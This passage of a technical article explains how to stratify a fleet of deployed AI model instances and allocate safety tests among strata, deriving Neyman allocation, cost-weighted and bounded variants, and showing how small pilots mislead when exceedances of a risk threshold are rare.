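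The total is 589, so the ideal cuts are at 196 and 393. The nearest running totals are 265 and 426, which puts the boundaries at 1,000 and 2,000 interactions and gives strata of 70,000, 26,000 and 4,000 instances. Taking roots limits the influence of the large first bin, which still counts for more than the sparse bins at the top.

The rule's weakness is that its boundaries depend on the number of bins. With bins 2,000 wide, the first would hold 96,000 instances, and the rule could not separate light from moderate use. With bins 500 wide and 55,000 instances in the first, the lower boundary would move from 1,000 to 500. Horgan notes that no theory gives the best number of bins, although the usual advice is to use many.

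The geometric rule doesn't need a histogram. Patricia Gunning and Jane Horgan, in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2004), started from an observation about skewed populations: near the best boundaries, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is often about the same in every stratum. If values are spread evenly within a stratum, its coefficient of variation is proportional to (k_h − k_(h−1)) / (k_h + k_(h−1)). Setting this equal for all strata gives k_h² = k_(h−1) × k_(h+1), so each boundary is a fixed multiple of the one below it. For L strata between a minimum k_0 and a maximum k_L, the multiple is

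r = (k_L / k_0)^(1/L)

If the least-used instance has 10 retained interactions and the most-used has 10,000, the geometric rule for three strata gives a common ratio of r = 10 and boundaries at 100 and 1,000. Gunning and Horgan compared this rule with the square-root rule on real lists of debtors, cities, colleges and banks, each cut into five strata. They had excluded five other populations as unsuitable, three of them because the variable was a proportion. The square-root rule needed samples of 94, 169, 133 and 117, respectively, to match the precision of a sample of 100 under the geometric rule.

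The rule is fragile because only the two most extreme instances determine the boundaries. A single instance with one retained interaction would move them from 100 and 1,000 to about 22 and 464. A single instance with 80,000 would instead move them to 200 and 4,000. The rule fails if any instance has an empty memory, because the minimum is then zero. Any fleet with new customers has such instances, so the evaluator would first have to put them in their own stratum.

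### Testing every large unit

Unlike these two rules, Lavallée and Hidiroglou's algorithm, from *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988), is designed to create a take-all stratum. For a given precision, it looks for the boundaries that require the smallest sample when everything above the top boundary is tested and the rest is sampled.

The logic is easiest to follow with a single sampled stratum. Suppose T units are in the take-all stratum, and the other N units have standard deviation σ. If V is the largest acceptable variance for the estimated total, the sample needed is

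n = T + N²σ² / (V + Nσ²)

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the total number of messages sent by 100 tenants, with a standard error of 5 percent of the total. Ninety tenants have sent an average of 10,000 messages each (standard deviation 5,000), eight have sent an average of 100,000 each (standard deviation 30,000), and two have sent a million each. The true total is 3.7 million.

| Tenants in the take-all stratum | Sampled from the rest | Total sample |
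|---|---|---|
| None | 99 of 100 | 99 |
| The 2 largest | 66 of 98 | 68 |
| The 10 largest | 6 of 90 | 16 |

Without a take-all stratum, the evaluator has to examine almost every tenant, because a sample that misses either of the two very large ones gives an estimate that is far off. Once the ten largest tenants are in the take-all stratum, the rest are so similar that a sample of six is enough. Moving an eleventh tenant into that stratum would increase the total number examined, so the search stops. The full algorithm extends this search to several sampled strata. It starts from rough boundaries, computes the sample size n, shifts the boundaries to reduce n, and repeats until n stops falling.

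Horgan reports that analysts of a US Census Bureau retail survey found the search could stop at a sample size that was only a local minimum, or fail to converge. A later version by Marcin Kozak moves one boundary at a time at random and keeps the moves that help. On the list of US cities, Baillargeon and Rivest (2011), in *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, needed a sample of 137 cities with the original search and 114 with Kozak's. The simple geometric boundaries, with no take-all stratum, needed about 100. For the debtors and colleges, Kozak's search also found smaller samples when a take-all stratum was not required.

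Some agencies set the cutoff by how many units they can survey. Choudhry (2018), in *Sample Design for the Survey of Enterprises in Philippines*, wanted to include every enterprise that operated in several regions or industries, but there were nearly 4,800 of them. A cutoff of 500 employees reduced the group to 278. A developer could do the same with large tenants that each have one shared adapter. But it should not copy the survey's "take-none" stratum, which left out the smallest enterprises, 40 percent of the list, because they accounted for at most 5 percent of employment in each group. Neyman's caution about skipping large strata with low rates applies to lightly used instances.

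### What the size rules optimize

All three rules are meant to give a precise estimate of the size variable itself, such as the average number of retained interactions. The evaluator instead wants the share of instances that exceed a threshold. Every instance counts equally toward that share, so size alone is no reason to test the largest instances in the example. They may still deserve a take-all stratum if they are few and their results are hard to predict.

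Precision suffers even when the study variable is continuous and closely related to size. Baillargeon and Rivest designed samples of Swedish municipalities to estimate average real estate value with a standard error below 5 percent of the mean. When they used the same samples for tax revenue, the errors were 6.9 percent with geometric boundaries and 7.4 percent with the square-root rule. To bring the errors below 5 percent, they needed 40 municipalities instead of 24 with geometric boundaries, and 36 instead of 19 with the square-root rule.

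*A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification* (Rivest, 2002) uses two models to account for differences between the study variable and the size variable when searching for stratum boundaries. The first relates the study variable to the size variable through a log-linear regression. The second assumes that the two variables are the same for most units and differ widely for a few. Neither model resembles an outcome that is 0 for 99 instances in 100.

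For a rare outcome, the best place to cut is where the exceedance rate jumps. Suppose that in the illustrative fleet, 0.02 percent of instances below 5,000 retained interactions exceed the threshold, and 10 percent of those above 5,000 do. The square-root rule puts the top boundary at 2,000, so the top stratum mixes 2,900 low-risk instances with 1,100 high-risk ones. If the tests are split efficiently in both cases, moving the boundary to 5,000 would reduce the variance of the estimated rate by about a quarter, but the histogram doesn't show that the jump is there.

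*Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many database records satisfy a condition, a 1-or-0 outcome that takes a lot of work to check. The method checks a first sample, trains a classifier on the results, and sorts the remaining records by the classifier's score. It then uses a second small sample to estimate how mixed the outcomes are along that ordering, and chooses the cuts and sample sizes together on that basis. Only the order of the scores matters, and a poor classifier only reduces the precision of the estimate, as any poor choice of strata does.

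Something similar could work for a fleet, with volume, domain and tenant size as inputs to the classifier. But the classifier would have few exceedances to learn from, since 300 tests would turn up only two or three at a rate just under 1 percent. A developer could instead train the model to predict the raw test score, which every tested instance has, and stratify the fleet by predicted score. Until a developer has such data, the square-root rule on retained interactions is a reasonable start, since it can handle empty memories and is less affected by an occasional outlier. Hidiroglou and Kozak (2018), in *Stratification of Skewed Populations*, note that the boundaries from such approximate rules are inflexible and not optimal. However, an optimizer has little advantage if it is applied to the wrong variable.

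### Giving each instance one domain

Domain is harder to stratify by than volume, which is a number. An instance usually covers many subjects, and because strata cannot overlap, the evaluator has to give it a single label, such as its dominant topic. The Philippine survey took this approach with enterprises below its cutoff that operated in several industries, assigning each the region and industry of its largest establishment. Assigning both together avoided combinations in which the enterprise had no establishment, which could have resulted from choosing the largest region first and then the largest industry.

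For dangerous capabilities, labeling an instance by its dominant topic can hide relevant memories. An assistant that mostly drafts invoices but has worked through thirty conversations on network intrusion would be labeled "office work". The alternative is to label an instance by any sensitive topic in its memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) indirectly supports this option. The paper measured how often an agent chose worse tool settings with biased memories than with neutral ones. When the biased share of the memories varied from 0 to 100 percent, a small fraction was enough for nearly the full effect. Biased memories are not the same as sensitive ones, but the result suggests that a few memories can change an instance whose history is otherwise ordinary.

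The "any topic" label becomes less useful as memories grow. If one conversation in a thousand touches on chemistry, about 10 percent of instances with 100 retained conversations will have at least one such conversation, and so will about 86 percent of instances with 2,000. The label then mostly reflects conversation volume. Requiring a minimum number or share of conversations on the topic avoids this. The evaluator also needs a fixed order of priority for instances with two sensitive topics, and should expect the labeling software to make some errors.

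### Too many cells

Three levels of volume, four domains and three tenant sizes make 36 cells. Ten pilot tests in each would use 360 tests, possibly the whole budget, and would reveal little, because ten tests in a cell where 1 percent of instances exceed the threshold would include no exceedance about 90 percent of the time. Even two tests per cell, the minimum needed to estimate the variance within each, would require 72 in all.

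Official surveys merge cells for the same reason. The Philippine survey had 17 regions and 18 industries, or 306 possible cells. Eight of the industries were so small that each became a single national stratum with no regional figures, which left 178 strata. Bombelli and Sacco (2025), in *A way to manage a stratification on continuous variables*, compared two designs for a list of about a million Italian businesses. The standard one crossed sector with fixed classes of turnover and employees, which gave 210 strata. The other used an optimizer to set the boundaries within each sector, which gave 64. With the same sample of about 15,000 businesses, the optimized design reduced the relative error in estimated turnover from 1.00 to 0.71 percent. It could keep the standard design's errors with a sample of only 5,555.

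A developer should not expect savings on that scale. Part of the gain came from better boundaries rather than fewer cells. Turnover, the variable under study, also helped form the strata, and no usage record predicts exceedance as well as turnover predicts itself.

The main reason to merge cells is that they have similar expected exceedance rates, not similar names or sizes. If light users rarely exceed the threshold in any domain, one stratum can hold all of them. A small cell with a high expected rate should stay separate, since merging it would add its exceedances to a large stratum that otherwise has few. When the evaluator has no idea of the rates, it makes sense to drop the trait with the weakest evidence first, currently tenant size, and differences in model version or memory design last. The number of tests also limits the number of strata. With 300 tests and at least 30 per stratum,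 the fleet can have at most ten strata.

### The illustrative fleet

For the fleet of 100,000 instances, the evaluator keeps the square-root rule's boundaries of 1,000 and 2,000 retained interactions. Two of the fleet's four domains are general, and the other two, computer security and laboratory science, are technical and sensitive. The evaluator combines the 12 light-use cells into one stratum. They split moderate use into general and sensitive domains, since a sensitive history might matter before the volume of use does, and split heavy use into two groups by tenant size. This reduces the 36 cells to five strata, so running ten pilot tests in each would require 50 tests.

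| Stratum | Cells merged | Instances | Assumed exceedance rate | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light use | 12 | 70,000 | 0.1% | 70 |
| B: moderate use, general domains | 6 | 18,000 | 0.5% | 90 |
| C: moderate use, sensitive technical domains | 6 | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| D: heavy use, small and mid-size tenants | 8 | 3,000 | 8% | 240 |
| E: heavy use, large tenants | 4 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
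| Whole fleet | 36 | 100,000 | 0.76% | 760 |

The rates are assumptions for illustration. Strata D and E contain 4 percent of the instances and 58 percent of the exceedances. Such concentration makes stratifying worthwhile, but exceedances in a real fleet may be far less concentrated.

The evaluator can also use the table to check the merging rule. Merging E with A would raise the variance of the estimated fleet-wide rate by about 70 percent, even with the best division of tests among the remaining strata. Merging E with D would raise it by only about 1 percent, although one stratum's rate is two and a half times the other's. A developer interested only in the fleet-wide rate could treat all heavy users as one stratum and leave tenant size out.

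## Allocating tests when exceedance rates are known

After defining the strata, the evaluator must decide how many tests to give each one. Suppose the evaluator knows the exceedance rates in the five strata of the illustrative fleet, which range from 0.1 percent among light users to 20 percent among heavy users at large tenants. Nobody knows these rates before testing, but assuming them lets the evaluator calculate the best allocation, and estimates can later replace the true rates.

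### Deriving Neyman allocation

Each stratum contributes (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h to the variance of the estimate. Multiplying out the bracket splits this into a part that shrinks as n_h grows and a part that does not depend on n_h at all. The second part, which comes from the finite-population term, lowers the variance by the same amount however the evaluator divides the tests. That leaves one sum to minimize:

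Σ w_h² / n_h, where w_h = (N_h / N) S_h

The numbers of tests n_h must add up to the budget n. Lagrange's method builds this condition into the problem by adding it to the sum with an unknown multiplier λ:

L = Σ w_h² / n_h + λ(Σ n_h − n)

Setting the derivative with respect to n_h to zero gives −w_h² / n_h² + λ = 0, so n_h = w_h / √λ. The value of λ follows from the condition that the tests add up to n, and the result is Neyman allocation:

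n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

The sum in the denominator runs over all strata. A stratum gets more tests if it is larger or if its results are more mixed.

One more test in stratum h would lower the variance by roughly w_h² / n_h². At the best allocation, this quantity equals λ in every stratum. If it were larger in stratum E than in stratum A, the evaluator could move a test from A to E and get a more precise estimate with the same number of tests.

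*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses the same derivation to explain proportional allocation. If w_h is just the stratum's share N_h / N, without S_h, the solution is n_h proportional to N_h. The sum is then the one in Hoeffding's inequality, not the variance. This inequality limits the probability of a large error for any outcomes between 0 and 1, so proportional allocation is best for an evaluator who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the rates are. Neyman allocation can do better, but it requires information about S_h.

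### Why tests follow the square root of the rate

For a 1-or-0 outcome, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so the rule becomes

n_h ∝ N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

When exceedances are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1, so S_h is close to √p_h. A stratum with four times the exceedance rate of another should therefore get about twice as many tests per instance. In the illustrative fleet, E's rate is 200 times A's, and the square root of 200 is about 14. Because a fifth of the instances in E exceed the threshold, the factor 1 − p_h reduces the ratio of tests per instance to about 12.7.

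It may seem more natural to send tests where the exceedances are, in proportion to N_h p_h. This turns out to be a poor way to estimate the fleet-wide rate. If n_h = n × N_h p_h / (N P), the variance, leaving out the finite-population term, is

Σ (N_h / N)² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h = (P / n) Σ (N_h / N)(1 − p_h) = P(1 − P) / n

This equals the variance of a simple random sample. In the illustrative fleet, 1,000 tests allocated this way would find about 83 exceedances, compared with about 8 in a simple random sample, but the estimate of the fleet-wide rate would be no more precise. The extra exceedances come from the small strata D and E, while A gets only 92 tests for its 70,000 instances. A developer that mainly wants to find dangerous instances may accept this.

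### A thousand tests in the illustrative fleet

For a budget of 1,000 tests, the allocation depends only on the size and exceedance rate of each stratum. The number of tests in a stratum is 1,000 × N_h S_h / 5,816, where 5,816 is the sum of N_h S_h over all strata.

| Stratum | Instances N_h | Rate p_h | S_h | N_h S_h | Tests | Share of instances tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light use | 70,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 2,212 | 380 | 0.5% |
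| B: moderate use, general domains | 18,000 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 1,270 | 218 | 1.2% |
| C: moderate use, sensitive technical domains | 8,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 1,120 | 193 | 2.4% |
| D: heavy use, small and mid-size tenants | 3,000 | 8% | 0.271 | 814 | 140 | 4.7% |
| E: heavy use, large tenants | 1,000 | 20% | 0.400 | 400 | 69 | 6.9% |

Light users still get the most tests, although they are the least likely to exceed the threshold, because they make up 70 percent of the fleet and even a small error in their rate noticeably shifts the fleet-wide estimate. If the evaluator gave stratum A only 100 tests, each exceedance found there would represent 700 instances and add 0.7 percentage points to the estimate, nearly as much as the fleet-wide rate of 0.76 percent. The variance from A alone would then exceed the total variance under Neyman allocation.

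The share of instances tested rises from about 0.5 percent in A to 7 percent in E. As a result, the design weight is about 184 in A and about 14 in E. Without the weights, the estimated rate from an average sample, which has about 30 exceedances, would be 3 percent, four times the true rate.

The next table compares Neyman allocation with three other ways to divide the same 1,000 tests. The standard errors leave out the finite-population term, which would lower them by at most about 1 percent.

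| Stratum | Proportional to size | Proportional to expected exceedances | Equal split | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 92 | 200 | 380 |
| B | 180 | 118 | 200 | 218 |
| C | 80 | 211 | 200 | 193 |
| D | 30 | 316 | 200 | 140 |
| E | 10 | 263 | 200 | 69 |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.264 | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.184 |

A simple random sample has a standard error of 0.275 points, so proportional allocation improves on it only slightly. To match the precision of Neyman allocation, the evaluator would need about 2,060 tests with proportional allocation and about 2,230 with a simple random sample. Most of the benefit of stratifying this fleet therefore comes from testing some strata more heavily than others.

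The equal split would need about 1,270 tests to match Neyman allocation, far fewer than proportional allocation would. This is partly luck, because the larger strata in this fleet have the lower rates, which brings the values of N_h S_h closer together. If the strata had the same S_h but very different sizes, proportional allocation would be the best choice and an equal split could be much worse.

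### The gain over proportional allocation

In his 1934 paper, Neyman found the allocation without calculus, by splitting the variance into three parts. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, a US Census Bureau report, writes the split for an estimated total. For an estimated rate it becomes

Var(P̂) = V_prop + Σ n_h (w_h / n_h − S̄ / n)² − Σ (N_h / N)(S_h − S̄)² / n

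Here V_prop is the variance under proportional allocation, and S̄ is the average of S_h over all instances, Σ (N_h / N) S_h. Only the middle part depends on how the evaluator divides the tests. As a sum of squares it cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when n_h is proportional to N_h S_h. This proves that Neyman allocation is the best possible and also gives its gain over proportional allocation:

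V_prop − V_Neyman = Σ (N_h / N)(S_h − S̄)² / n

The gain is the variance of S_h across the fleet, divided by the number of tests. In the illustrative fleet, the mean S̄ is 0.058, and the variance of the estimate falls from 6.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.38 × 10⁻⁶. Strata D and E contain 4 percent of the instances but account for about 70 percent of this gain, because their values of S_h are furthest from the mean.

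By the same formula, proportional allocation needs 1 + CV² times as many tests for the same precision, where CV is the coefficient of variation of S_h. In the illustrative fleet, CV is 1.03, so proportional allocation needs 2.06 times as many tests.

The middle part can also be larger than the last one, which makes the variance higher than under proportional allocation, as when tests are allocated according to expected exceedances. Neyman warned of this in 1934 and advised sampling in proportion to size when it is impossible to say in advance which characteristics a survey will study. However, he supported adjusting the sample sizes in a survey of the Polish working class, because the share of workers varied widely between districts and the characteristics under study were all closely related to the number of workers.

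#### When the gain is negligible

Neyman allocation gains nothing over proportional allocation if S_h is the same in every stratum, even if the exceedance rates are very different. Suppose half of a fleet has a rate of 10 percent and the other half 90 percent. Stratifying with proportional allocation removes 64 percent of the variance of a simple random sample, because the rates differ so much. But S_h is 0.3 in both halves, so Neyman allocation also gives them equal numbers of tests.

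Neyman allocation usually gains little for common outcomes because √(p(1 − p)) changes little in the middle of its range, from 0.46 at a rate of 30 percent to 0.49 at 60 percent. With half the fleet at each of these rates, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by about 0.1 percent compared with proportional allocation. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 10 percent instead, it lowers the variance by about 40 percent. An evaluator therefore gains more from Neyman allocation when using a strict threshold that few instances exceed than when using one near the typical score, provided that the strata separate the risky instances from the rest.

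*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* used smaller or weaker models to predict which benchmark questions would be hard for a stronger one, divided the questions into five strata by predicted difficulty, and allocated the labels accordingly. At equal precision, this method needed an average of 22.9 percent fewer labels than a simple random sample, compared with 55 percent fewer in the illustrative fleet.

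The paper's rule is also much closer to proportional allocation than Neyman's formula would be for the fleet. It adds 0.75 to the estimated S_h of every stratum so that a low estimate doesn't leave a stratum with too few labels. Since S_h cannot exceed 0.5 for a 1-or-0 outcome, the share of questions labeled can differ between strata by at most a factor of 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.7. The results nevertheless came close to those of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations, which suggests that the strata did not differ enough for a more extreme allocation to help much.

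Larger gains are common in surveys of quantities such as population or turnover, where a few units can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) uses a sample of 24 cities to estimate the total 1930 population of 64 large US cities, which was 19.6 million. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.4 million. Putting the 16 largest cities in one stratum and sampling both strata in proportion to their number of cities reduces this to 1.4 million. Taking 12 cities from each stratum, which is close to Neyman allocation, reduces it to 1.0 million.

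Proportional allocation gives every tested instance the same design weight, so the share of exceedances in the sample can be used directly as the estimate. Cochran notes that this saves time when a survey has many quantities to estimate. The saving is small with modern software, but equal weights also mean that forgetting to apply them doesn't change the estimate.

#### How many tests for a given precision

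An evaluator who starts from a target precision instead of a budget can turn the formula around. If V is the largest acceptable variance, Neyman allocation requires

n = S̄² / (V + Σ (N_h / N) S_h² / N)

The second term in the denominator is the finite-population correction. For a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in the illustrative fleet, V is one millionth, and Neyman allocation needs about 3,160 tests, compared with about 6,520 for proportional allocation. Because of the correction, halving the standard error to 0.05 points would multiply the number of tests by about 3.3 with either method, instead of by four. Neyman allocation would then need about 10,580 tests.

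### When some tests cost more than others

Tests on heavily used instances may cost more, because the model has to process a longer memory with each prompt. Let c_h be the cost of one test in stratum h. The evaluator first subtracts any fixed cost, such as building the test environment, from the budget, and this does not affect the split between strata. The evaluator then minimizes the variance for a total cost of C = Σ c_h n_h.

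Cochran gives a short proof, due to the statistician Alan Stuart, that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers a_h and b_h, the inequality says that (Σ a_h²)(Σ b_h²) is at least (Σ a_h b_h)², with equality only when the two lists are proportional. Taking a_h = w_h / √n_h and b_h = √(c_h n_h) gives

(Σ w_h² / n_h)(Σ c_h n_h) ≥ (Σ w_h √c_h)²

The first bracket is the part of the variance that depends on the allocation, and the second is the cost. The right-hand side does not contain n_h, so no allocation can push the product of variance and cost below it. The product reaches this minimum when w_h / √n_h is proportional to √(c_h n_h), which means

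n_h ∝ N_h S_h / √c_h

The same split therefore gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget and the lowest cost for a fixed variance. With equal costs it reduces to Neyman allocation. For a fixed budget C, the numbers of tests are

n_h = C × (N_h S_h / √c_h) / Σ N_k S_k √c_k

Suppose a test in D or E costs four units and a test in A, B or C costs one. The earlier allocation would then cost 1,627 units, 791 for A, B and C and 836 for the 209 tests on heavy users. Under the new rule, the same budget gives the following allocation.

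| Stratum | Cost per test | Tests, ignoring cost | Tests, allowing for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 380 | 512 |
| B | 1 | 218 | 294 |
| C | 1 | 193 | 259 |
| D | 4 | 140 | 94 |
| E | 4 | 69 | 46 |
| All strata | | 1,000 | 1,205 |
| Total cost | | 1,627 | 1,625 |
| Standard error (percentage points) | | 0.184 | 0.174 |

The ratio of heavy-user tests to light-user tests falls by half, because the square root of four is two. The evaluator can run about 200 more tests in total, and the variance falls by 10 percent. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from taking S_h into account.

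Smaller differences in cost matter even less. A report by DaCoTA, a European road-safety project, works through a survey of turnover at 1,190 inland shipping companies. Interviews with one-ship companies cost 30 euros each, twice as much as the others, because the captain is often traveling. Allowing for this reduces the number of interviews with one-ship companies from 132 to 117 and raises the number with the middle group from 108 to 137. On the same budget, the variance falls by only 3.5 percent.

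Costs can differ by more than this in AI products, as with the nearly twelvefold gap between long and short record searches at Duke University's hospitals. That gap would cut the number of tests in the expensive strata by a factor of 3.4 relative to the others. Even so, cost would rarely justify testing risky instances at a lower rate than safe ones. In the illustrative fleet, a test in E would have to cost 160 times as much as one in A for the two strata to warrant the same sampling fraction.

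### Whole numbers of tests

Wright (2017), in *Exact optimal sample allocation*, lists three practical faults in Neyman's formula. It rarely gives whole numbers, rounding them may not give the smallest variance, and it can allocate more units to a stratum than the stratum contains. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) states the full problem as choosing a whole number n_h for each stratum, between a lower and an upper limit. Neyman's formula gives the solution when the evaluator drops the limits and allows fractions.

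An exact solution in whole numbers is easy to compute by adding one test at a time:

1. Give every stratum one test, or two if the sample must also provide an unbiased estimate of the variance.
2. For each stratum, compute N_h S_h / √(n_h(n_h + 1)), where n_h is its current number of tests.
3. Add one test to the stratum with the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tests run out.

The value in step 2 comes from how much the next test in a stratum would reduce w_h² / n_h. Going from n_h to n_h + 1 tests reduces it to w_h² / (n_h + 1), a difference of w_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)). Ranking the strata by the square root of this difference gives the same order and keeps the numbers smaller.

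A greedy rule, which always takes the best next step, gives the best overall allocation here, though such rules often do poorly on other problems. Morikawa and colleagues show that the total reduction in variance is the sum of the reductions from the individual tests, and that within a stratum each test reduces variance less than the one before. The best allocation therefore consists of the tests with the largest reductions across all strata, and the greedy rule selects these in order from largest to smallest. The allocation is thus optimal after every test, so an evaluator who has to stop early has not wasted any.

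Wright's 2014 report gives an example in which rounding does not produce the lowest variance. Three strata have 47, 61 and 41 units and standard deviations of 10, 6 and 4, and the sample size is 10. Neyman's formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. Rounding down leaves two units to place, and giving them to the strata with the largest fractional parts produces 5, 4 and 1. The greedy rule produces 4, 4 and 2, and its variance is 2.5 percent lower. A second unit in the third stratum halves that stratum's contribution to the variance, while a fifth unit in the first stratum reduces its contribution by only 20 percent.

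In the illustrative fleet, the greedy rule gives 380, 218, 193, 140 and 69 tests, the same as rounding. Rounding matters mainly when many strata get only one or two tests each. The Census Bureau's Service Annual Survey has 391 strata, so always rounding up could add hundreds of units to the sample. With five or ten strata and several hundred tests, an evaluator can safely round.

The greedy rule is older than its use in sampling. Wright (2012) showed that it solves the same problem as dividing the 435 seats of the US House of Representatives among the 50 states. The House method, equal proportions, also starts with one seat per state and hands out the rest one by one, using state population in place of N_h S_h.

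Software is available for both approaches. *Optimal Allocation*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, describes rounding by fractional parts, the method used in the example that went wrong. Raim's *allocation* (2025) provides the greedy rule as an R package. A second function adds units until the variance falls below a target, which suits an evaluator who has a required precision but no fixed budget.

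#### Staying within a budget

With unequal costs, the greedy rule divides N_h S_h by √c_h and otherwise works the same way, so it picks the test that lowers the variance most per unit of cost. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, derived this version from his earlier work on deciding which of several boxes to search next for a hidden object.

The guarantee is slightly weaker when costs differ between strata. *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) uses the same three strata with costs of 9, 4 and 1 dollars per unit and a budget of 55 dollars. Rounding the formula to the nearest whole numbers gives four units in each stratum, which costs 56 dollars. The greedy rule stops at 47 dollars because the next unit costs 9 dollars and would exceed the budget. No allocation costing 47 dollars or less has a smaller variance,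 but one that costs exactly 55 dollars has a variance 15 percent lower.

The money left over is always less than the cost of the next test, so this matters only when the budget covers a handful of tests. With 1,000 tests, an evaluator can spend the remainder on any affordable test and lose almost nothing.

### Upper and lower limits

#### Strata that run out of instances

Neyman's formula can ask for more tests than a stratum has instances. In the DaCoTA example, it allocates 93 of the 300 interviews to the largest shipping companies, but there are only 60 of them. The standard remedy, which survey statisticians call the recursive Neyman algorithm, is to test the whole stratum and apply the formula again to the rest:

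1. Apply Neyman's formula to all strata.
2. Wherever the result is at least N_h, set n_h = N_h. These become take-all strata.
3. Subtract their tests from the budget and apply the formula to the remaining strata.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining result is below N_h.

The sample includes all 60 of the largest companies. The other 240 interviews go to the two remaining groups, 132 to one and 108 to the other. The variance is less than a quarter of what it would be under proportional allocation.

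The repetition is necessary because tests released by one stratum can push another over its limit. Suppose, unrealistically, that the evaluator of the illustrative fleet has 21,000 tests. In the first round, E gets 1,444 tests for its 1,000 instances, while D gets 2,939 for its 3,000, which is within its limit. After E becomes a take-all stratum, D's share rises to 3,005, so D becomes one too. The remaining 17,000 tests go to A, B and C, which have plenty of instances.

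Practitioners used this algorithm for years before *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* proved it optimal in 2021. The key step shows that the multiplier applied to N_h S_h never falls from one round to the next. A stratum that reaches its limit would therefore also reach it in every later round, so the algorithm never has to revisit the decision to fix it there.

For a 1-or-0 outcome, take-all strata, in which every instance is tested, are rarer than in business surveys. Stratum h becomes take-all only when the total number of tests, n, is at least Σ N_k S_k / S_h, which hardly depends on the stratum's own size. In the illustrative fleet, E would be tested in full only if the fleet-wide total reached 14,540 tests. Even for a tiny stratum with an exceedance rate of 50 percent, which gives the largest possible S_h, the total would have to be about 11,600. Having only a few large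 tenants is therefore not enough to justify testing all of them if the only aim is a precise fleet-wide rate.

Smaller fleets reach the limit with fewer tests. Suppose a developer has 460 tuned adapters, of which 400 have an exceedance rate of 1 percent and 60 have a rate of 30 percent. With 160 tests, Neyman's formula allocates 65 to the smaller group, which has only 60 adapters. The evaluator therefore tests all 60 and uses the other 100 tests on the larger group.

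#### Strata that get too few tests

Lower limits work in the opposite direction. An unbiased estimate of the variance within a stratum needs at least two tests, and a developer may set a higher floor for other reasons. Wójciak (2022), in *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem*, proves that a mirror image of the recursive algorithm gives the best allocation:

1. Apply Neyman's formula to all strata.
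2. Wherever the result is at or below the floor, set n_h to the floor.
3. Subtract these tests from the budget and apply the formula to the remaining strata.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining result is above its floor.

Here too, raising one stratum to its floor takes tests from the others and can push another below its floor. Suppose the evaluator wants at least 135 tests in each stratum of the illustrative fleet. At first only E falls short, with 69 tests, while D has 140. Raising E to 135 leaves 865 tests for the other four strata, and D's share drops to 130. The evaluator then has to raise D to 135 as well, which leaves 351 tests for A, 201 for B and 178 for C.

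The floor nearly doubles the number of tests in E but raises the variance of the fleet-wide estimate by only about 4 percent. Near the optimum, the variance changes slowly as tests move between strata. A moderate floor therefore adds little variance, although a floor high enough to take many tests from A would add more.

#### Both limits together

Applying the two recursive algorithms one after the other may not work when some strata have floors and others have caps. Capping one stratum frees tests for the others, which can lift a stratum already set to its floor back above it, so setting it there may have been wrong. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) develops a recursive method that handles floors and caps together.

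With only a few strata, the greedy rule is simpler. The evaluator starts each stratum at its floor instead of at one test and skips any stratum that has reached its cap. In Wright's example of three strata and ten units, suppose the floors are 1, 2 and 3 and the caps are 5, 6 and 4. The floors use six units, and the remaining four go, in order, to the first, first, second and first strata. The final allocation is 4, 3 and 3 units, with a variance 7 percent higher than that of the best allocation without limits.

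## Allocating tests when exceedance rates are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the exceedance rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. The usual solution is a pilot, a small first round of tests that supplies rough rates for the main round. This works well for common outcomes. But when exceedances are rare, a small pilot gives estimated rates of zero for most strata, and an evaluator who treats those rates as truly zero can get a worse estimate than from a simple random sample.

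### What ten pilot tests can show

Suppose the evaluator of the illustrative fleet has 1,000 tests and spends 50 of them on a pilot, ten in each stratum.

| Stratum | True exceedance rate | Chance that ten tests find no exceedance | Share of the fleet's exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 99% | 9% |
| B | 0.5% | 95% | 12% |
| C | 2% | 82% | 21% |
| D | 8% | 43% | 32% |
| E | 20% | 11% | 26% |

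In 77 percent of pilots, strata A, B and C all show no exceedances. Their estimated rates, and therefore their estimated S_h, are then zero, so the raw formula allocates them no tests in the main round, even though they contain 42 percent of the fleet's exceedances. If the pilot found one exceedance in D and two in E, all 950 remaining tests would go to those two strata, 658 to D and 292 to E.

An evaluator who then counted the rates in A, B and C as zero would estimate the fleet-wide rate at about 0.44 percent, when the true rate is 0.76 percent. The standard error calculated from the same data would be less than 0.04 percentage points, so the estimate would look precise despite being at least eight standard errors too low.

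The opposite problem occurs when a pilot happens to find an exceedance in A, which happens in about one pilot in a hundred. A's estimated rate is then 10 percent or more, at least a hundred times too high. If the other strata had the same results as before, A would get 94 percent of the main round and B and C would again get nothing.

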